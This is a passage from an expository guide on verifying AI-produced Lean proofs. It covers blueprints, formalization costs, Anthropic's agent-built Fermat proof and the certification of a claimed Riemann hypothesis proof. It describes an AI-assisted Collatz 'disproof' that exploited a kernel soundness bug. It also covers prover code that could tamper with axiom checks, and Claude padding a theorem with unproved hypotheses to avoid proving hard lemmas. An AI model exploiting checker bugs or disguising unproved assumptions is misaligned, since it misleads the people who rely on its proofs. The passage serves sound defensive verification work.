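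It can also help to weaken the theorem until it no longer needs the leaf that is hard to formalize. Levent Alpöge found a one-page argument that refutes Erdős's conjecture without giving a fixed δ. The number theory it needs is much more elementary, and Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* lists a Lean version that depends only on the three standard axioms. This is enough for a recipient who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

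### What to formalize first

New steps should usually be formalized before established results. Thousands of people have used the Golod–Shafarevich inequality since 1964, whereas nobody had seen OpenAI's construction before May. Suppose a standard theorem has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and would take 100,000 lines to formalize, while a new lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong and would take 2,000 lines. Formalizing the lemma removes 50 times as much risk for a fiftieth of the work. These figures are invented, but the real differences can easily be that large.

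However, old literature is not completely reliable. Buzzard, who is 99.9% sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, complains in Xena about papers that assume results "known to the experts". A conditional theorem at least exposes such an assumption, because someone has to write it down exactly. If nobody can find a published proof of that exact statement, it belongs with the new steps.

Among steps of similar risk, those with the most nodes depending on them deserve priority. These are often definitions, because a mistake in the definition of a central object affects every statement about it. Reviewers' doubts are also a good guide, as with Scholze's theorem. A reviewer who still can't follow a lemma after spending a day on it has already found a weak point.

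As with a prover's own Lean sketches, it makes sense to look for false statements before proving any node. Buzzard learned this when he had AI systems write an exposition of some theory he needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. He read it through without noticing that one of the claims was false, then passed it to Logos, a company with a formalization tool, which gave him an explicit counterexample. At that stage he only had to correct the text.

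### How a nearly finished graph can mislead

If one leaf is false, the graph is no longer evidence for anything above it. Suppose somebody types 2^x instead of 4^x in `prime_product`. The statement is now false, because the product of the primes up to 7 is 210 and 2^7 is 128. But `large` is even easier to prove from the false statement, and Lean still accepts every node above. The theorem about pairs is still true, but the graph no longer supports it.

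Errors also concentrate in the part that nobody has formalized. Suppose two of 100 separate lemmas are false, and a prover finds Lean proofs for 90 of the true ones. The graph is then 90% green, but both false lemmas are among the remaining ten. A lemma picked at random from those ten has a 20% chance of being false, compared with 2% for the original 100. The last few unproved lemmas are therefore the ones to examine most closely, especially if a capable prover has tried them and failed.

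The share of green nodes is a poor measure of progress. A prover could formalize the proofs of 99 easy lemmas and leave open a hundredth that only restates the conjecture. The recipient should read the list of open leaves and check whether each is really easier to believe than the goal.

The colors can be wrong too. `\leanok` is a claim by whoever wrote the blueprint, and the software's `checkdecls` command confirms only that the Lean names exist. The author also enters the dependencies by hand. In a discussion among Han, Commelin and Massot (2023), Massot called the absence of automatic links a very important feature, and Commelin wanted an explicit record of the intended structure. Manual entry is sensible because the plan has to exist before the code, but a forgotten `\uses` can make a node look fully proved when it depends on an open leaf. Monticone, Welleck and Avigad describe prose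 and Lean in existing blueprints as largely decoupled. Their tool LeanArchitect extracts the dependencies from the Lean code. A recipient without such a tool can run `#print axioms` on the main theorem and read the theorem's hypotheses.

A node can be colored correctly even if the prose beside it doesn't match the Lean statement. Avigad and colleagues report many such mismatches in OpenAI's October release.

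### Choosing nodes at random instead

A recipient might prefer to pick nodes at random, which takes no judgement about where the errors are. If a blueprint has 100 nodes and the budget covers formalizing 20, a random 20 will give a fair estimate of how carefully the blueprint was written. But as with spot-checking an ordinary proof, the sample will probably miss a single wrong node, and the theorem will still depend on dozens of unchecked steps scattered over the graph.

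If the recipient instead formalizes the goal and the 19 nodes nearest to it, those 20 may depend directly on only five statements. The other 75 nodes are there only to prove these five. The recipient then has an exact theorem with five hypotheses, and if all five are in textbooks, the recipient may not need the lower part of the blueprint.

Choosing nodes at random is more useful for reviewing what the kernel can't check, such as whether the prose matches the Lean code. If they differ at many nodes, a small sample will probably include a mismatch. If the choice isn't revealed in advance, the prover also can't limit its effort to the nodes the recipient will read. The recipient should read all the open leaves rather than a sample, since there are usually few of them.

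## What formalization costs

How many steps to leave open in a blueprint depends largely on what it costs to close them. That cost has five parts:

- writing the formal statement and any definitions the library lacks
- writing the proofs
- compiling the files, which includes the kernel's check
- having people review the statement and definitions
- maintaining the code as Lean and Mathlib change

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for the first two. The work of human review has fallen more slowly, and a prover that writes very long proofs can make compiling slower and maintenance harder than before.

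### How much longer a formal proof is

*Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) begins its history of proof assistants with Automath, which the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured it on compressed files, to reduce the effect of spacing and long names, and found a factor of about four for several texts.

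The factor is a poor measure of effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the Kepler conjecture among formalized theorems. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. Hales proved it in 1998, but the referees could not fully certify the proof, so he started the Flyspeck project to formalize it. He expected this to take about 20 person-years, and the project finished in 2014.

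Recent figures show how much the ratio of formal to printed length depends on what the library already contains. A graduate textbook on combinatorics took about 260 lines of Lean per page, roughly six times its printed length if a page has 40 lines. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports 270,000 lines for a 145-page paper on diffusion, or about 1,900 per page. The Lean version of Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 100,000 lines per page, but it also had to prove the large literature that Wiles cited. Lines per page are therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the proof may assume.

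### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Tianyi Peng is an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools. According to Anthropic, he set out in 2026 to test whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts had some success and then failed. The agents (copies of the model working in parallel) lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a Columbia project page, adds that they duplicated each other's work.

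The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). Each theorem statement is a separate entry that nobody can change after publication. As in a Lean sketch, an agent can prove a theorem from entries that are still unproved. Lean checks the proof using only those entries' statements, so agents working on different entries don't have to compile one another's code. Once every entry a theorem depends on has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

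The result is a dependency graph much like a blueprint's, except that its arrows come from Lean code. An agent that has lost its earlier context can check the graph to see what is still open. It can also search prose descriptions of the entries before writing a lemma that may already exist. Agents can also submit disproofs: in an earlier project on the platform, one agent disproved a lemma that lacked a boundary condition, and the agent that had proposed it published a corrected version.

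Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the successful run, which started on 7 August. Dozens of agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The agents wrote the statements, checked one another's work on them and proved them. People wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

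The agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines. About 7% of the lines, not counting boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an older Lean proof for certain exponents. Xena notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 up, so the smaller ones depend on that older proof.

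DAPLab (2026) takes the result as evidence that the agents' environment matters as much as the model. The early failures support this, but they weren't part of a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues say the data from their own smaller projects can't separate the platform's effect from that of newer models.

### Estimating the price

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The Fermat run produced about six billion output tokens with an internal model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the older model's list price as $50 per million output tokens, which makes

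6,000 million × $50 per million = $300,000.

This estimate leaves out the cost of everything the agents read. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives a full cost breakdown for a much smaller project. At list prices, its model use would have cost about $6,300, with output accounting for $826, or 13%. Most of the rest was for rereading the same code and library files. If output made up the same share of the Fermat run's cost, the total would be about $2.3 million.

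Rereading has since become relatively cheaper. Ilin's agents read about 250 tokens for every token they wrote. At that rate, the Fermat agents would have read 1.5 trillion tokens, costing about $300,000 at Fable 5.2's price for recently processed text. Output would add $240,000, so a list price between half a million and a little over two million dollars is plausible. Anthropic presumably paid less to run its own model, but it also paid for the failed attempts, staff and machines.

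Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant for his own Fermat project, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. Anthropic's spending produced a complete proof at once, but its versions of theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others cover only the special cases that this proof needs. The proof's documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. Buzzard's grant pays for a conditional proof, along with general additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern argument, which other number theorists can build on more easily.

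### Smaller projects

Ilin's theorem is about a hot plasma that no longer changes over time. Under certain conditions, its particles must be spread evenly with a bell-shaped distribution of velocities, the electric field must be zero and the magnetic field must be constant. Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state this. Over ten days in March 2026, Claude wrote 10,445 lines of Lean, about half of them definitions and supporting theory. Ilin wrote no code but spent about 50 hours supervising.

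Much of that supervision went into stopping Claude from adding hard lemmas to the main theorem as hypotheses instead of proving them. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 hypotheses, which Ilin reduced to 12. Someone therefore has to read a conditional theorem's hypotheses before judging whether its low cost was good value.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) estimate that formalizing the 500-page combinatorics textbook cost about $100,000. That is about $200 per page, or $300 for each of its 340 main theorems and definitions. About a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose work entered the final code. More than half went to agents that the team had to abandon after technical problems. Other agents used tokens trying to prove theorems that the book only cites. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that better organization could cut the cost by a factor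 of three to ten, even with the same model.

The best cost figures for research papers come from Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*. They formalized the main theorems of seven papers for $438 to $4,527 each at list prices, with a median of about $1,700. Five of the seven proofs take some results as axioms. In one case, the prover showed by counterexample that a lemma in the published proof was false as stated. The bound that depended on that lemma remained an assumption, so the formalization, which cost $688, is only a partial proof.

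| Project | Lines | Model use at list price | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | $300,000 for output alone | Internal model |
| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | About $100,000 | None |
| Plasma theorem | 10,445 | About $6,300 | $200 |
| Unit distance counterexample, with two assumptions | 14,831 | $2,481 | $200 for this and the next |
| Cycle double cover conjecture, with three assumptions | 5,713 | $438 | See above |
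| The textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, on Prove2Me | 151,000 | Not reported | $400 |

The last column shows why some reports make formalization sound almost free. With a flat monthly subscription, a heavy user can consume far more than the fee would buy at list prices. Ilin paid about a thirtieth of the list price, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about an eleventh. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a project that used a little-known proof assistant and needed only about $100 in subscriptions. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates $2,400 to $3,600 in subscriptions for selected results from an advanced book, while a single 13-hour run at metered prices cost about $1,300. Subscriptions have usage limits that providers can change, so an organization that wants to require formal proofs routinely should budget at list prices.

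### Review, compiling and maintenance

Cheap code can still need a lot of expert time. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a textbook project in which experts spent about six person-months on review and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Ilin's theorem also had a mistake that neither he nor Claude had noticed. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, found it in the only line he had checked. Ilin had taken a symbol to mean "smooth", but in Mathlib it meant "analytic", which is a stronger condition.

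Prove2Me limits this work by having people review only the goal, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas. Agents can add thousands of other lemmas without human review because the kernel checks how they support the goal. The amount of human review therefore depends on how much the statement contains, not on the length of the proof.

Compile time depends on the proof. Anthropic's Fermat code takes 5 hours and 52 minutes to build on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. At an assumed $5 an hour for such a machine, one build costs about $30. That is far less than the cost of writing the proof, but few mathematicians have such a machine. Shortening the code doesn't always speed up the build. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of Lean projects that AI agents maintain, where one change removed 12,515 lines and made the build 5% slower.

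Maintenance is harder to predict. When the archive moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling, while the previous upgrade had broken only 3 of 148. Agents do most of the repairs. For the Fermat proof, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Someone who only wants to check a proof once can avoid these repairs by using the same versions of Lean and Mathlib as the prover. But the old version of Lean may contain a kernel bug that a later one fixes, so an important proof may still need rechecking in a newer version.

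Mathlib would not accept the Fermat proof as written, for reasons Claude lists in an assessment that Anthropic published. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit, the code has no comments, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The duplication results partly from the design that made the run possible, which let each agent prove its theorem in isolation. It doesn't affect correctness, but maintainers have to deal with every copy.

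### Whether to formalize everything quickly

Asher (2026) argues in *Formalize everything, now!* that AI can now formalize mathematics at scale and should turn all known mathematics into one searchable, checkable library. Gloeckle and colleagues give an economic reason to start with textbooks. A new paper can be expensive to formalize because the prover must first build the theory that the paper cites. If a library already contained that theory, the cost per page should stay nearly constant. Mathlib is growing too slowly to supply that theory because people review every addition. By mid-2026, more than 2,600 proposed changes were open.

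Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the necessary background fills 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. Formalizing these at $100,000 each would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, before the savings the researchers expect. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) already call formalizing core graduate mathematics economically feasible, based on Meta's textbook library. However, Lean users have found fatal errors in the library's statements.

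In October 2026, Avigad and colleagues supported formalizing mathematics but opposed doing it as fast as possible. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable mainly if people can use it to generalize results, connect fields or improve definitions. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's code to have little lasting value of this kind. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." A rushed library could waste millions of dollars, discourage people from doing the work well and make it hard to start again.

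The claim about lasting damage is the most debatable, because replacing a bad library may cost little if AI keeps getting cheaper. But then waiting a year would also save money, which weakens the case for hurrying. A stronger concern is that once a famous theorem counts as formalized, it may be harder to get funding or credit for a version that others can use. Starting with statements is one way to use scarce human effort well. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) mentions the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of a leading journal in Lean without proving them.

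The objection is weaker when it is unclear whether a new result is true. Avigad and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean proof played a key role in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose prose proof they call mostly incomprehensible. Hariharan's slides separate verification from "canonisation", the work of making a formal proof part of a shared body of mathematics. Someone who only needs to know whether an AI system's theorem is true can verify the proof, review the statement, and skip canonisation.

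### A budget for a 30-page paper

Suppose a recipient wants a Lean proof of the main theorem in a 30-page paper. Mathlib lacks ten of the definitions, and the recipient will accept five cited results as named hypotheses. The budget below allows $3,000 for the model at list prices, which is between the $1,700 median for the seven research papers and the $6,000 that the textbook rate of $200 per page would give. Half goes to definitions and supporting theory, as in the plasma project. Experts cost $100 an hour.

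| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and supporting theory | Half of the model use | $1,500 |
| Proofs | The other half | $1,500 |
| Compiling | A rented machine for about ten hours | $50 |
| Reviewing the statement | 30 minutes per definition, one hour per cited result, two hours for the theorem | $1,200 |
| Supervising the prover | Ten hours | $1,000 |
| Maintenance for three years | Two repairs a year at $100 each | $600 |
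| Total | | $5,850 |

This comes to $195 per page. Replacing metered model use with a $200 subscription would lower the total to $3,050, over 70% of it for expert time. Supervision could take much longer (Ilin spent 50 hours on it), or almost no time if the prover succeeds on its own. A recipient who needs the result only once can drop the maintenance.

The five cited results are the largest risk to the budget. OpenAI's complete proof of the unit distance counterexample is about 80 times as long as the version by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, which makes two assumptions. The shorter version cost $2,481, so if cost grew in proportion to length, the complete proof would cost about $200,000. This is a rough estimate, but the recipient should decide which cited results to accept before agreeing on a price.

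## Checking a delivered proof in full

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Thousands of published results assume it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

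Nobody could have refereed this in the usual way. The next day, however, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The certificate follows four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for anyone who receives Lean code from an AI system. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them roughly like this:

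1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Reading the statement

The main theorem in Alpöge's code is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. The second name refers to a definition in Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. An equivalent version reads:

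```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The function is known to be zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false if it did not exclude them. At s = 1 the function has no finite value, but Lean has to assign it one, as with division by zero. Excluding 1 makes that value irrelevant.

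Reading the statement guards against accepting a valid proof of the wrong claim, and experts had already done most of that reading here. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. That proof would probably have failed if the library's definitions were badly wrong.

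A reader who still distrusts the definition of the zeta function can check a consequence that doesn't mention it. Under Robin's inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier notes that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality in Lean. The formal statement of the hypothesis is therefore strong enough to imply Robin's inequality, as it should be.

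### Compiling the code in a sandbox

Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. A malicious program could delete the recipient's files, so the recipient should compile in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. Successful compilation rules out missing files and proof steps that fail, but not a `sorry`, which produces only a warning, or a theorem other than the promised one. Compilation is still a precondition for everything else. Buzzard writes in Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about its Fermat proof until he had seen it compile.

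Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also documents the checks he ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the day of the release. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC that day. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library that redefines `riemannZeta`. Dozens of other people soon reported that the code compiled for them too. According to Maier, one of the later builds ran in a sandbox without network access and gave exactly the same proof.

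### Comparing the theorem with an independent copy

Even if the theorem line looks right, the prover's files can change what it means. They could define their own `RiemannHypothesis` as 1 = 1, or introduce notation that makes a weak statement look like a strong one. The recipient therefore needs a separate copy of the statement that the prover has not touched. For the Riemann hypothesis, a few lines are enough:

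```lean
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

This file is called the challenge, and the prover's code is the solution. A tool called comparator, which Reservoir's *Comparator* presents as a trustworthy judge for Lean proofs, checks one against the other. It works as follows:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox.
2. It exports the proof to a plain data file.
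3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient wants, through other checkers.

The comparison has to cover the definitions the statement uses as well as the statement itself. Otherwise, it would miss a change to the definition of a term like `sumTo`.

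The Lean community wrote a challenge that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Sutherland's version covers five theorems, because Alpöge also proved related statements about other functions. These five statements and what they depend on total 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. Nearly all of the 51,692 come from Mathlib or Lean itself, so a reader doesn't have to review them all from scratch.

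### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms` rules out hidden gaps and invented assumptions. For all five theorems, it listed only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also found that none of the files outside Lean's core declares an axiom.

The list can also reveal that a proof depends on Lean's compiler. Lean's kernel can be slow at long calculations, so Lean lets a proof run the calculation as a compiled program and accept the answer as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference explains that this adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with any library code that replaces a definition with a faster version. If the fast version disagrees with the definition even once, a prover may be able to derive a false theorem. External checkers can't confirm such a calculation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A recipient who wants several checkers to examine the whole proof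 should therefore forbid these axioms in advance.

The command runs in the same Lean session as the prover's code. Because that code could in principle tamper with the command's output, comparator examines the axioms again in the exported file.

### Exporting the proof

The exported file contains definitions, statements and proof objects, but no programs to run. Checking this file instead of the source prevents the prover's code from interfering with the checker. Lean's compiled files are less suitable because Lean's own rechecking tool does not check that they are structured correctly, so an attacker could craft an invalid file that makes the tool give a wrong result.

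For the Riemann hypothesis, the export is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed. Sutherland published it with its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so people who had built the code on different machines could easily confirm that they had the same proof.

The export also lets a recipient skip the compilation. Sutherland's instructions for checking the published files with comparator require about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space, but not a build of Alpöge's code. The export is a complete proof, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need the source. It therefore makes sense to require provers to deliver an export along with the source. The recipient should still produce the challenge themselves, because it determines what the check establishes.

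### Running several checkers

The last step protects against a fault in any one checker. A *checker* in this sense is a complete kernel that reads an exported or compiled proof and decides whether every step is valid. By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had results from four of them:

| Checker | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel as a separate program | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files at about 18:17 |
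| nanoda | An independent kernel by Chris Bailey, in Rust | Accepted the export at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | A kernel in Lean, with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted the export at 21:19, after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | A kernel in Lean by Mario Carneiro, close to the official design | Accepted all compiled files at about 21:55 |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit at first but passed after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because they did not support one of its data types, so they neither confirmed the proof nor found an error in it. The newer con-leche in the table supports the type, and Maier lists con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof by 22 November.

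The joint statement also lists Lean's official kernel as a checker of the exported proof. According to Maier, that kernel had not finished checking the full export by the morning of 22 November, and neither had the kernel stage of comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The official kernel can use only one thread for this job, so it takes many hours. This is a minor gap in the evidence, since the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other kernels had accepted the export.

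### What the certificate covers

The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention Alpöge's other four theorems. For those, a recipient can rely on Sutherland's checks but has to read the formal statements separately. The four include the analogous claim for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. News reports called this claim the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a name that mathematicians often use for a claim about much broader families.

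For many purposes, knowing that the hypothesis is true is enough. A paper that proves "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then X" now establishes X, and its author doesn't need to understand Alpöge's code. But a mathematician who wants to prove the hypothesis for the broader families needs the ideas, which the certificate doesn't supply. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard telling The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

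Alpöge's note explains the argument only in fragments. He traces it to Stepanov's method, which was used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that are zero to a high order at many points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "zero to a high order", and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for imitating it. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He expects others to simplify the argument greatly and plans to write it up properly.

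Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Torres also reports that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft is far easier to read than 17 million lines of Lean, but readers have to find its errors one by one, and failing to find any more would not show that the rest is right.

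### The kernel fault of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The Lean proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a programming mistake in the kernel.

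Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Nanoda had an unrelated mistake, which its developers had fixed a week before the report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

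Listing the axioms or comparing the statement would not have exposed this proof. Only another checker that was up to date could have done so. That checker's design also has to be independent. Lean4lean was written separately from the official kernel, but it copies the kernel's handling of the relevant feature and had the same fault.

AI has made such faults easier to find. After the July report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more programming mistakes, which the developers have fixed. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people began to wonder whether AI agents would exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to. But a recipient who requires a formal proof because they don't trust the prover can't rely on it to behave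 well.

### A checker with its own proof

To help find faults in checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena offers a public test suite with 140 cases that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject. But tests cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of, so Breitner wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

Breitner's first design, from 30 July, was meant to justify every step of every proof in a simple system of set theory while checking it. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, so he abandoned it. His later checker, con-leche, avoids that extra work because a single proof covers all its future runs. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and needs about 31% fewer processor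 instructions than the official kernel.

The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each value of the type becomes a member of that set. Since a statement in Lean is a type and its proofs are the values, a true statement becomes a set with a member, while a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5 becomes the empty set. The theorem is that the whole of any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts can be translated this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, that proof would translate to a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

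Lean's official kernel checked this theorem, although the purpose of con-leche is to avoid relying on that kernel. A kernel fault could matter here only if the proof about con-leche happened to exploit it. That risk is much smaller than the risk of trusting the kernel with every future proof from an unknown prover, and people can run other checkers on this one proof. The same family of models wrote con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this matters little because Nanoda, which Bailey wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof.

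The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but computers run a compiled version. To guard against faults in Lean's compiler, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs in Lean, to show that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method. A compiler fault would have to affect both languages in a compatible way for the two programs to accept the same false proof.

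Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command that makes these tools easier to use:

```
lake check --paranoid
```

By default, `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The command checks only whether the proofs are valid, so the recipient still needs comparator to check that they prove the right theorem.

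### What still has to be trusted

Verified checkers greatly reduce the trusted base, but apart from the formal statement itself, three things remain:

- **The compilers and supporting software.** At least one checker has to run as its source code says it should. The sandbox and comparator also have to work.
- **The hardware.** A processor error could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Repeating the check on different machines makes this very unlikely to go unnoticed.
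- **Set theory.** The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions.

Some assumption like the one about set theory is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the claim that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones.

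In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form, for example as Robin's inequality. A Lean proof of the hypothesis would therefore show that it follows from axioms that set theorists have studied for decades, although this alone wouldn't show that ZFC is enough without the large cardinals. If those axioms turned out to be contradictory, the contradiction would affect far more than proofs by AI.

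### Whether second checkers are worth the cost

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that all this machinery is worthwhile. In his blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Collatz episode to the one de Moura draws. Paulson argues that there is no need to store proof objects at all. In Isabelle and similar systems, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create. If a theorem exists, the kernel must have approved every step, so the system can discard the steps and save a lot of memory.

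The usual argument for storing proofs is that a second program can check them later. Paulson replied on 30 July that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere, but that won't start when the first car breaks down. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also accepted the unsound proof.

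Paulson thinks a kernel with very few rules protects better. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining data types and recursive functions. Isabelle derives these from more basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't make a false statement provable. This takes much more work, but it leaves fewer places for a serious fault. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had such faults too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, a proof assistant with a smaller kernel, or Candle, a verified version of it.

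In a postmortem published two days later, De Moura argues that the second checker did add protection, because the false proof needed a fault in each of two programs. A recipient with a current version of nanoda would have been safe. He adds that nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that Selsam found. These mistakes are close to the cases Paulson had asked for, though they came from a deliberate search and nobody had used them to pass off a theorem as proved. The main risk for someone who receives proofs from a capable AI system is a deliberate search for such faults.

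Verifying a checker can also expose faults before anyone exploits them. Mario Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that work on verifying that checker had already helped find and fix one soundness bug. The July fault was in a part that had not yet been verified, and de Moura says finishing the verification would have exposed it.

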